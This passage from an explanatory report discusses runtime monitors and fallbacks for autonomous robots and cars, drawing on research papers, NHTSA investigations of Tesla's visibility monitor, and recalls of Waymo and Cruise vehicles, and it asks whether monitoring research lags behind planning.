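On a real drone, finding possible landing places took 5.8 seconds, and listing the dangers took between 3.7 and 15.7 seconds, depending on the language model. The system did both before the alarm and stored the results, so neither delayed the response. After the alarm, checking a description took 0.011 seconds and planning the path took 1.28 seconds on average. In simulated flights, Ganai and colleagues report that the system's plans were more successful and safer than those of a version of AESOP, which didn't avoid dangers such as fires on the way to its recovery area.

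FORTRESS's ability to recognise danger depends heavily on the embedding model that compares the descriptions. In a test with a walking robot in a room under construction, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe descriptions) was 90 percent with one embedding model but 73 and 66 percent with two others. Asking a reasoning model directly gave between 64 and 87 percent. FORTRESS was much faster, but only its best version scored above that range.

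Preparation also doesn't help with every kind of fallback. Engineers still write the general strategies by hand, and the system treats dangerous areas as fixed circles. Ganai and colleagues leave moving obstacles, and fallbacks such as merging into another lane of traffic, to future work. Even in the 1.28 seconds that planning takes, the car in fog would travel 26 metres, so it would have to start braking before the plan was ready.

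### Can a monitor be judged without its fallback?

Engineers have good reasons to test a monitor by itself. Its developers may not know which vehicle will use it, and several vehicles may use it with different fallbacks. If a test of the whole system ends in a crash, the crash alone doesn't show whether the alarm was late or the response was wrong. Engineers can also use recorded data to measure detection delay and the time between false alarms without putting anyone at risk.

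But these measurements alone don't show which monitor is better, because that also depends on the car's speed and how it responds to an alarm. Suppose monitor P has a detection delay of 0.4 seconds and raises a false alarm every ten minutes, while monitor Q has a delay of 1.5 seconds and raises one every 100 hours. In the fog at 20 metres per second, only P is fast enough. At 15 metres per second, both are, and Q is clearly better because it raises far fewer false alarms. P's false alarms may be tolerable if they only make the car slow down briefly, but if each one makes the car stop in a lane of moving traffic, P could cause more accidents than it prevents.

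The fallback also determines how much a wrong diagnosis matters. Peddi and Bezzo (2023), in *A Decision Tree-based Monitoring and Recovery Framework for Autonomous Robots*, consider a robot that can't tell which of two faults it has. Correcting for the first fault would make the robot hit an obstacle if it actually had the second, while correcting for the second avoids the obstacle in both cases, though the robot may drive less well. Their system predicts where the robot could go under each combination of fault and correction, rejects any correction that could cause a collision, and chooses the most cautious of the rest. The robot can therefore stay safe even when the monitor misidentifies the fault, but a test that counted only correct diagnoses would record this as a failure.

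A poor diagnosis can also force a more drastic response than necessary. Steinbauer-Wagner, Fürbaß and colleagues (2024), in *A Hierarchical Monitoring and Diagnosis System for Autonomous Robots*, report this problem with their own prototype for a robot logistics competition. Its diagnoses at different levels were not well integrated, so the robots were often uncertain about the state of the world and needed aggressive recovery strategies that could discard useful progress.

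Testing a monitor on its own is still useful for ruling it out. If its delay is longer than the time available at every speed the vehicle will use, its alarms will come too late whatever the fallback. A good result shows only that the monitor might help. To show that it prevents accidents, engineers have to test it with the fallback and surrounding traffic, since a car that stops safely for a lorry may still cause a crash behind it.

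## What investigations and recalls show about detection on public roads

On public roads, a detector operates alongside its fallback and in surrounding traffic, and some failures in the United States leave a public record. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, publishes its own summaries of its defect investigations. A manufacturer that recalls a vehicle must send NHTSA a report giving the company's account of the defect. Manufacturers often repair driving software with an over-the-air update, so a recalled car may never visit a garage.

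### Cameras that lost sight of the road

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. It relies on cameras alone, and glare, fog or dust can blind them. In mid-2021, when Tesla began to phase out radar, it added a runtime monitor, which it calls a degradation detection system, meant to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver.

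NHTSA began investigating this monitor in October 2024, after four reported crashes in poor visibility. In March 2026 it widened the inquiry from 2.4 million to 3.2 million vehicles and upgraded it to an engineering analysis. NHTSA must take that step before it can seek a recall, according to Malay Mail's *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes* (2026).

By then NHTSA had identified nine crashes, in which one person died and one was injured. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes the agency reviewed, the monitor did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras "and/or" gave no alert until immediately before the crash. NHTSA does not say how many crashes were misses and how many were late alarms. Tesla's responses also revealed crashes in which FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had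 never detected it. The monitor presumably uses the same camera images that FSD uses for driving, so the same glare could cause both to fail.

Tesla started work on an improved monitor on 28 June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting it to NHTSA. Tesla later estimated that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. Even in those three, an earlier warning would have prevented the crash only if the driver had acted on it. The estimate also suggests that the update would have made no difference in the other six. NHTSA is concerned about the updated monitor as well as the original. In March the agency still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, and it planned to examine six more recent incidents.

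Tesla has been more confident in public. In April 2025 it told investors that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates the degradation that glare causes. It has also posted that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". However, Tesla describes FSD as an assistance system whose driver must pay attention and intervene if needed.

In July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 questions in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Several ask for the quantities researchers use to judge a monitor.

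| What NHTSA asked for | What the answer would give |
|---|---|
| Time from an obstruction coming into view to the system recognising it | Detection delay |
| Time from the last visibility alert to each crash | Lead time |
| Numbers of correct alarms, false alarms, misses and correct silences | Detection rate and false alarm rate |
| Alarm thresholds, and reasons for changing them | How Tesla balanced misses against false alarms |
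| Conditions the system cannot recognise | Known blind spots |
| Monthly mileage in each driving mode | Crashes for the distance driven |

NHTSA asks for the error counts for two versions of the monitor, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". It also asks about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to the limits of driving by camera alone. The letter doesn't describe the document's contents.

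NHTSA also asks why Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024. Without the chime, a driver may overlook the alert even when the monitor has detected the fog. NHTSA suspects that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had become too hard for FSD, or that they were responsible for stepping in.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave the company until 23 September for eight of them, including the details of each crash. The answers about detection delay, error counts and the missing chime were still due in August. The analysis was apparently still open in October 2026, when Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* described it in the present tense.

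The same article reports a crash on 13 October in Fairfield, California. A Tesla drove through a freeway closure marked with cones, flares and emergency lights, and seriously injured two officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators have not confirmed that FSD was active, and nobody has established that poor visibility played a part. If the driver's account is true, a silent yellow icon would have been unlikely to wake him.

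### Water that the car detected and entered

Waymo's taxis have no driver to warn, so the software must choose and carry out a fallback. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour (about 18 metres per second). Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with NHTSA, states that the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". The Washington Times (2026) reported from San Antonio that the flood swept the car away but nobody was hurt.

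Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles over a defect in how they respond to flooded roads. It says that on faster roads, the car may slow but not stop when it detects a lane that may be too deeply flooded to cross. An evaluation that checked only whether the monitor detected the water would have counted this as a success.

The word "potentially" makes it unclear how good the detection was. A camera or lidar can detect the surface of water more easily than its depth, and the car may have slowed because it was uncertain. Slowing helps only if the car uses the extra time to gather more information or to stop. Waymo left the report's cause field blank, so readers can't tell from the filing whether the software underestimated the danger or judged it correctly but had too weak a rule for responding.

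Waymo's first remedy, on the day of the accident, was to narrow the cars' operating domain. It used weather-related controls and map changes to keep them away from fast roads at times and places with a raised risk of flooding. This was quick, but it changed neither the detector nor the response, and it works only where somebody foresees the flood. Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the report in May, and NHTSA replied that Waymo would have to describe that remedy in an amended report.

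### Closed lanes, officers and school buses

Waymo's other recent recalls concern closed freeway lanes, officers directing traffic and stopped school buses, all of which human drivers meet fairly often. The table's details on the spring closures and the school buses come from Waymo's own filings, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its details on the officer and the autumn closures come from AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* and Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, which are press accounts of two filings from November 2026.

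| Situation | Did the software recognise it? | What the cars did |
|---|---|---|
| Closed freeway ramps in Phoenix, April 2026, six events | No | Drove past closure signs into planned construction zones |
| Closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area, May 2026, seven cars | Unclear | Drove between cones into lanes with active construction |
| Officer directing traffic, May 2026, one crash | Yes | Stopped, then moved off while other traffic hid the officer |
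| Closed freeway lanes, October and November 2026, 11 events | Apparently not, in at least eight | Entered the closed lanes |
| School buses with flashing lights, recall of December 2025 | Yes | Stopped or began to stop, then moved off too early |

The Phoenix case is the clearest failure of recognition. The construction zones there were planned in advance, so the cars could have identified them from an up-to-date list of closures, without cameras. Waymo's remedy included operational changes to identify planned zones better.

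The Bay Area events are harder to classify. Waymo attributes them to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. If the software recognised the cones but ranked another hazard above them, a better detector would not have helped. The June recall of 3,871 vehicles addressed both possibilities with software that recognises construction zones better and gives them higher priority. The software also slows the car when it detects that the car may be in a construction zone, as a fallback for uncertain recognition. Waymo began to resume freeway trips on 25 June, and all its driverless cars had the update by 29 June.

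It did not prevent eight more incidents involving Waymo cars and closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo tightened its operating limits on 6 November, but three cars still entered a construction zone on 9 November. Around the same time, a Waymo tried to get past a rolling roadblock, in which police cars weave slowly across every lane to hold traffic back. Hogan writes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the manoeuvre confused him when he first met it, but he slowed down and stayed behind. A list of planned closures can't include a roadblock that police set up on the spot, so the car has to recognise it or at least respond cautiously.

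In mid-November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from driving on the state's freeways, calling the operation an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Engadget, *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*). A spokesman attributed the ban to repeated entries into active construction zones containing workers, vehicles and equipment (TecnoAndroid, *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*). Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide and filed two recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

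Waymo told Engadget that the recalls were voluntary and "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach", and that the closed-lane events had caused no collisions or injuries. This is only partly reassuring, because even if one entry in ten ended in a collision, a run of 11 entries without one would still happen about 31 percent of the time.

The crash with the officer shows a different weakness. The car correctly recognised the officer's signal to stop and waited at the line. Crossing traffic then blocked its view of the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car drove into a vehicle coming from behind a large obstruction. A check for unfamiliar images would probably have missed the problem, because a clear junction looks normal and the missing information was the stop signal from a few seconds earlier.

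A rule that takes earlier events into account could have caught this. For example, the rule might say that after an officer signals a car to stop, the car must not move until an officer signals it to go. A similar rule for school buses would keep the car stopped until the lights stop flashing. Both rules still depend on recognising the first signal. The officer rule also needs an exception for an officer who walks away, or the car might wait until a remote operator intervenes. Waymo reports that it knows of no other collision linked to this defect. It finished updating its cars on 6 November.

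The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that, since the school bus recall, NHTSA has opened an inquiry into nearly 3,000 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the update of late 2025 failed. It also reports that most of the school bus violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy.

### A car that misjudged its own collision

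An older case concerns how a car detects its own state. On 2 October 2023, in San Francisco, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres.

In its recall report the following month, which covered 950 vehicles, Cruise explained that the software had detected the collision but classified it as a side impact. Pulling out of traffic is usually safer after a side impact, but with a person under the car, the only safe response was to stay still. The detection was correct and prompt, but the misclassification led the software to choose a harmful fallback.

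Regulators also objected to how Cruise disclosed the crash. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that October and accused the company of withholding footage of the dragging, which Cruise denied. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty because its first crash reports had left out the dragging.

### Stops that got in the way

On 20 December 2025 a power failure switched off traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. Waymo later said that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. It said that the cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that requests had come in faster than staff could answer them.

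Each request may have been reasonable, but there were too many of them. In a hypothetical example, staff can answer 60 requests a minute and 100 arrive each minute. After ten minutes, 400 cars are waiting, and the last will wait almost seven minutes. Testing a single vehicle would not reveal this delay, because it arises when a power failure or a storm sets off hundreds of alarms together.

Needless braking is the milder form of the problem. In 2022 NHTSA opened an evaluation of 695,000 Teslas over unexpected braking. It closed the case on 2 July 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). On the same day, it sent Tesla the 24 questions about missed and late warnings. One was what Tesla had done since April 2023 to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes had affected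 the number of misses. It is reasonable to suspect that they increased misses, since reducing false alarms often does, but NHTSA has not published any finding that they did.

Waymo faces the same trade-off with water. A car that stops for every wet patch will block roads after ordinary rain, while one that only slows may drive into a flood.

### What the records leave out

The nine Tesla crashes don't give a detection rate, because nobody files a report when a monitor detects fog and the driver takes over in time. The monitor's miss rate would be 50% if it gave timely warnings in nine other dangerous situations, but 0.1% if it gave them in 8,991. Waymo's 11 closed-lane events don't give a rate either, since the filings don't include how many closed lanes its cars avoided.

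The size of a recall doesn't show how many events occurred either. Waymo's flood report describes one event, but the recall covers 3,791 vehicles because they all had the defective system.

Most of these cases were also recorded because something visible went wrong. If a monitor misses thick dust on an empty road, there is no crash to report. The monitor doesn't log what it misses, so someone has to discover the failure another way, such as through a passenger's complaint or another driver's video. Waymo's closed-lane events are a partial exception, since Waymo reported them although the vehicles hit nothing.

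Even crash records can be incomplete. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. A letter from Senator Markey's office says that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends data to Tesla. If so, the worst crashes are among the most likely to be missing from what the letter calls a "self-selected dataset".

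The filings are hard to learn from because they are often vague about causes and can come late. Waymo left the cause blank in both the construction-zone and flood reports. The crash with the officer happened in May 2026, but Waymo did not file the recall until November, after it had finished the repair. According to AutoSpies, the delay was partly due to discussions between Waymo and NHTSA about how robotaxis should handle manual traffic control.

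Much of the best evidence may stay secret. Companies can ask NHTSA to treat their answers as confidential and supply a redacted version for the public. When NHTSA questioned Tesla about its robotaxis in Austin, Tesla requested confidential treatment and no public version of its response was available, according to Bloomberg Law's *NHTSA Staff Sought Ride in Tesla Robotaxis in Austin Last Month* (2025). Redactions in federal crash records also limit what the public can learn about the three crashes covered in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026). Tesla could request the same protection for the error counts that NHTSA demanded in July. The agency might then know how often the monitor misses poor visibility, but outside researchers could not check.

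## Whether monitoring is neglected compared with planning

The Waymo cars in Phoenix could plan a path past the closure signs, but they did not recognise that the ramps were closed. Some researchers see a similar imbalance in robotics research. They claim that researchers work less on monitoring than on planning, that monitoring gets less work than safety requires, and that the reasons lie in how research is organised. The first claim could be true even if the other two are false.

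### Who says so, and on what evidence

Wilkins, Lee and Berry (2003), in *Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams*, described "great interest" in algorithms that generate plans but "less work" on using plans to control what happens during execution. They gave no count or citation for this, and they made the remark while introducing their own software, which alerts a human controller when events threaten a team's plan or its members. Controlling execution is also broader than monitoring, because it includes deciding how to respond.

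Two surveys from 2005 are more directly about monitoring. Pettersson's survey of execution monitoring in robotics found that monitoring was mostly a small part of work on other things. Fritz (2005) wrote in *Execution Monitoring* that the problem had received "comparatively little attention" and that very little of the work was principled. Fritz had read widely but did not count papers either. Fritz also had a reason to call the subject neglected, because the survey proposes a research project on a part of the problem that Fritz considers especially neglected.

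Nine years later, Ghallab, Nau and Traverso (2014) made the same complaint in *The actor's view of automated planning and acting*, writing that their field had produced "numerous planners, but very few actors". An actor is a system that carries out tasks and uses planning as one of its tools. One of their examples is the port of Bremen, which handles cars arriving by ship. The plan has six steps (unload, unpack, store, wait for an order, treat, deliver) and is simple enough to write by hand. The difficulty comes when a car turns out to be damaged or a storage area is unavailable, because the system then has to notice the problem and work out new steps. The example therefore supports more work on planning during execution as well as on monitoring.

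The textbook *Automated Planning and Acting* has five chapters on planning and acting with different kinds of model. It covers monitoring "briefly" in a later 34-page chapter, *Other Deliberation Functions* (2016), along with sensing, learning and two other topics. This gives only a rough idea of how much attention each receives, since a textbook on planning would naturally give most of its space to planning. *Deliberation for autonomous robots*, a survey by Ingrand and Ghallab, treats monitoring as one of five main functions, along with planning, acting, observing and learning. Its abstract doesn't compare how much research each has received.

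These informed opinions agree, but most come from people who work on AI planning, and Ghallab co-wrote three of the works. They are good evidence that planning researchers paid little attention to monitoring, but weaker evidence about engineering as a whole.

### The same work under other names

Industrial control engineers had studied fault detection for decades by the time of these surveys, but they rarely called it execution monitoring, so a planning researcher could easily have overlooked their work. But Bjäreland had already compared approaches from control theory, artificial intelligence and computing in *Model-Based Execution Monitoring* (2001), with industrial processes and unmanned aircraft in mind. Fritz adapted Bjäreland's framework and discussed control theory as related work.

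This objection removes part of the supposed gap, because engineers had thoroughly studied how to detect faults such as a bad encoder or a weak motor by comparing predictions with measurements. But that comparison doesn't show whether a delivery robot's plan still makes sense after the customer has moved the drop-off point, or whether its camera has missed a pedestrian. Research on fault detection therefore provides little evidence about whether those problems were neglected.

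### What the counts show

Monitoring research has grown since these complaints. Chirayil Nandakumar and colleagues report that publications on anomaly detection in robotics grew by 415.4 percent from 2015 to 2022, even though their search ended in September 2022. The smallest paper counts that give this percentage are 13 in 2015 and 67 in 2022, so the growth may have started from a very small base.

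The figure doesn't cover planning, so it can't show whether the gap between the two fields has narrowed or widened. Suppose planning papers rose from 200 to 500 a year while anomaly detection papers rose from 13 to 67. The ratio of planning papers to anomaly detection papers would have fallen from about 15:1 to about 7:1. If planning papers had risen to 1,400 instead, the ratio would have grown to about 21:1.

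The search terms also included words such as "anomaly", "outlier" and "novelty", but not "fault" or "failure". If some researchers switched from the term "fault detection" to "anomaly detection", part of the growth is only a change of vocabulary.

Reviews of monitoring for machine learning in general show a similar rise. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) includes 136 studies and found a steady increase in studies per year from 2019, with the most in 2024. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) covers a similar subject a year later but includes only 94 studies. The total depends heavily on what reviewers decide to include, so comparing the counts from a monitoring review and a planning review would mean little.

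Of those 94 studies, 39 are websites for software tools, and since 2023 most of the studies each year have come from outside academic publishing. A count of academic papers would miss this work, and probably also much of what car companies do, such as Tesla's monitor for poor camera visibility.

Learned robot policies have led to many new detectors, including Sentinel, SAFE and ActProbe. A newer one, *RoboMonitor* (2026), learns first from unlabelled robot runs and then from a smaller labelled set to recognise the phase of a task and whether the robot has failed or finished. Its designers contrast it with reward models, which also signal task progress, because monitoring is its main objective. This contrast suggests that some related work still treats monitoring as secondary, much as Pettersson found in 2005.

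*Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), a survey of robots that plan and act with large models, also has a section on monitoring. It describes checks before, during and after an action. One system, ABot-AgentOS, runs checks while the robot is running, on each skill, and again before it lets the task end. Another, Mission-Level Runtime Assurance, reports "unknown" when it lacks the evidence to decide whether the robot has broken a constraint. Monitoring is clearly an active subject, but the number of policies that need it has grown too, so more detectors don't necessarily mean a smaller gap.

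A count of papers on both subjects over the same years would show whether the gap persists. No such count has been found, nor has any direct statement from 2025 or 2026 on whether monitoring still lags behind planning. Wertheim and Brafman exclude checks scheduled by the planner from their definition of monitoring, but other researchers include them, and this choice could shift many papers between the two counts.

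### Whether safety requires more

Monitoring is neglected if another year of research on it would prevent more harm than another year on planning. Even a large gap between the amounts of research on the two would not show this, because planning may need more work, or researchers may already have solved the easier monitoring problems.

The planning researchers mainly address other concerns and don't answer this question. Ghallab and colleagues argue that the neglect of acting has kept automated planning out of practical use. Fritz wants plans to remain valid and, where possible, optimal as the world changes. Wilkins and colleagues want to warn people of physical danger, but they don't try to show that a lack of research has caused accidents.

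Road incidents support both sides. A better visibility monitor might have helped in some of the Tesla crashes, but Waymo's car drove into the flood after detecting it. Handling the planned closures in Phoenix may have required better operations more than research.

More monitors don't necessarily make people safer either. Wilkins and colleagues cite a study of a children's intensive care unit in which 86 percent of alarms were false. Staff who hear so many false alarms may start to ignore real ones.

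A better argument for more research is that current monitors of learned systems often perform badly. The runway monitors of Dario and colleagues rejected too many correct answers for safety-critical use, and ActProbe did no better than a trivial detector on a real humanoid robot. People already want to use these systems, so better monitors are clearly needed. The field seems too young to conclude from these results that the problem is so hard that more research would achieve little.

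### Clean problems and shared competitions

Ghallab and colleagues suggest several reasons why planning attracted more attention. Planning is easier to formalise than acting, because a planner can take a description of a problem and return a plan. It also avoids the difficulties of observing and changing the real world. An actor has to gather information and make many kinds of decision, and these functions are hard to combine into one package.

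Fritz points out that artificial planning problems usually include only features that matter, so almost any difference between the expected and the actual state affects the plan, whereas a real robot encounters many differences that don't. If a delivery robot's model contains only its route and whether the pavement is blocked, a blocked pavement obviously requires a response. On a real street there are also pigeons, puddles and parked bicycles, and the monitor has to identify which of them threaten the delivery. A researcher who works only on artificial problems may never encounter this difficulty.

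Competitions also gave planning a common format. According to Wertheim and Brafman, the planning language PDDL came from the International Planning Competition of 1998, and almost all classical planners now accept it. A research group can therefore test a new planner on the same files as everyone else without owning a robot. Monitoring has some shared test data, such as the ALFA flights and the road-anomaly benchmarks, but no agreed measure of success.

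These differences are real, but the claim that they drew researchers away from monitoring is conjecture. Competitions can also reward monitoring. Wertheim and Brafman describe the CLIPS Executive, a system that won the 2018 RoboCup German Open and a planning and execution competition called PExC. Its planner assumes that every action works as intended and that the robot has complete information about the state of the world. To compensate, the system checks an action's preconditions before starting it, corrects the plan after outside events, and keeps reassessing its goals.

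### Rare failures

Monitoring research often needs examples of things going wrong, and working robots don't supply many. Chirayil Nandakumar and colleagues describe an industrial robot project that generated artificial sensor anomalies because real ones were scarce. *Multi-Domain Indoor Dataset for Visual Place Recognition and Anomaly Detection* (2025) notes that it can be hard to collect suitable data and to identify the anomalies in them. Keipour and colleagues had to disable an aircraft's controls in flight to get their recordings.

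There is good evidence that scarce failures make this research slower and more expensive, but nobody seems to have measured how many researchers chose another subject as a result. The explanation also fits some kinds of monitoring better than others. Engineers can compute a Kalman filter's residual or set a speed limit for fog without recorded failures, but they still need failures or realistic substitutes to find out how many a detector misses.

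### Monitors built for one system

A monitor that works on one machine may need a lot of work to suit another. Wilkins and colleagues found this when they built two versions of their software, one for Army units with hundreds of people, robots and vehicles, and one for small teams of robots. The alerts in both versions fit the same eight categories, such as a broken plan constraint or a system problem, but they often had to tailor the monitoring algorithms to the task. In the Army version, they used coarse terrain data because detailed data took too much computation. In the robot version, they had to adjust how the processor divided its time so that the monitoring ran at least once a second.

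This is first-hand evidence that monitors are laborious to build, but it doesn't explain why planning would get more attention, because a planner also needs a description of each robot's skills and surroundings. Planning researchers separated the general algorithm from the description of the problem. Monitoring researchers have done something similar, since one program can check any rule in signal temporal logic and one CUSUM formula can add up any residual. But a monitor's thresholds and calibration data still have to come from the particular machine, which makes a new monitor harder to try out than a new planner.

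### Work split among several fields

Control engineers, formal methods researchers, machine learning researchers and roboticists all work on monitoring, but they often publish in different places. *ROSMonitoring in Action* (2026), a paper about monitors for the robot software framework ROS 2, cites related tools from a workshop on robotics software engineering and a journal on software tools. A machine learning researcher might never read either. Chirayil Nandakumar and colleagues found that even researchers who study anomalies in robots don't share a definition of "anomaly".

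The split is therefore well documented, but its effect on the amount of research is not. It could slow progress if people in one field repeat work already done in another, or it could increase the amount of research because each field develops its own methods. Planning is similarly divided between AI researchers who plan sequences of tasks and roboticists who plan movements, and it has still grown.

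The complaints may stem more from this split between fields than from any actual shortage of research. A planning researcher who looks through planning journals will find little on monitoring and may reasonably call it neglected, while control engineers publish hundreds of papers on fault detection elsewhere. Testing this explanation would require searching all of these fields for terms such as "fault detection", "anomaly detection", "runtime verification" and "failure prediction".
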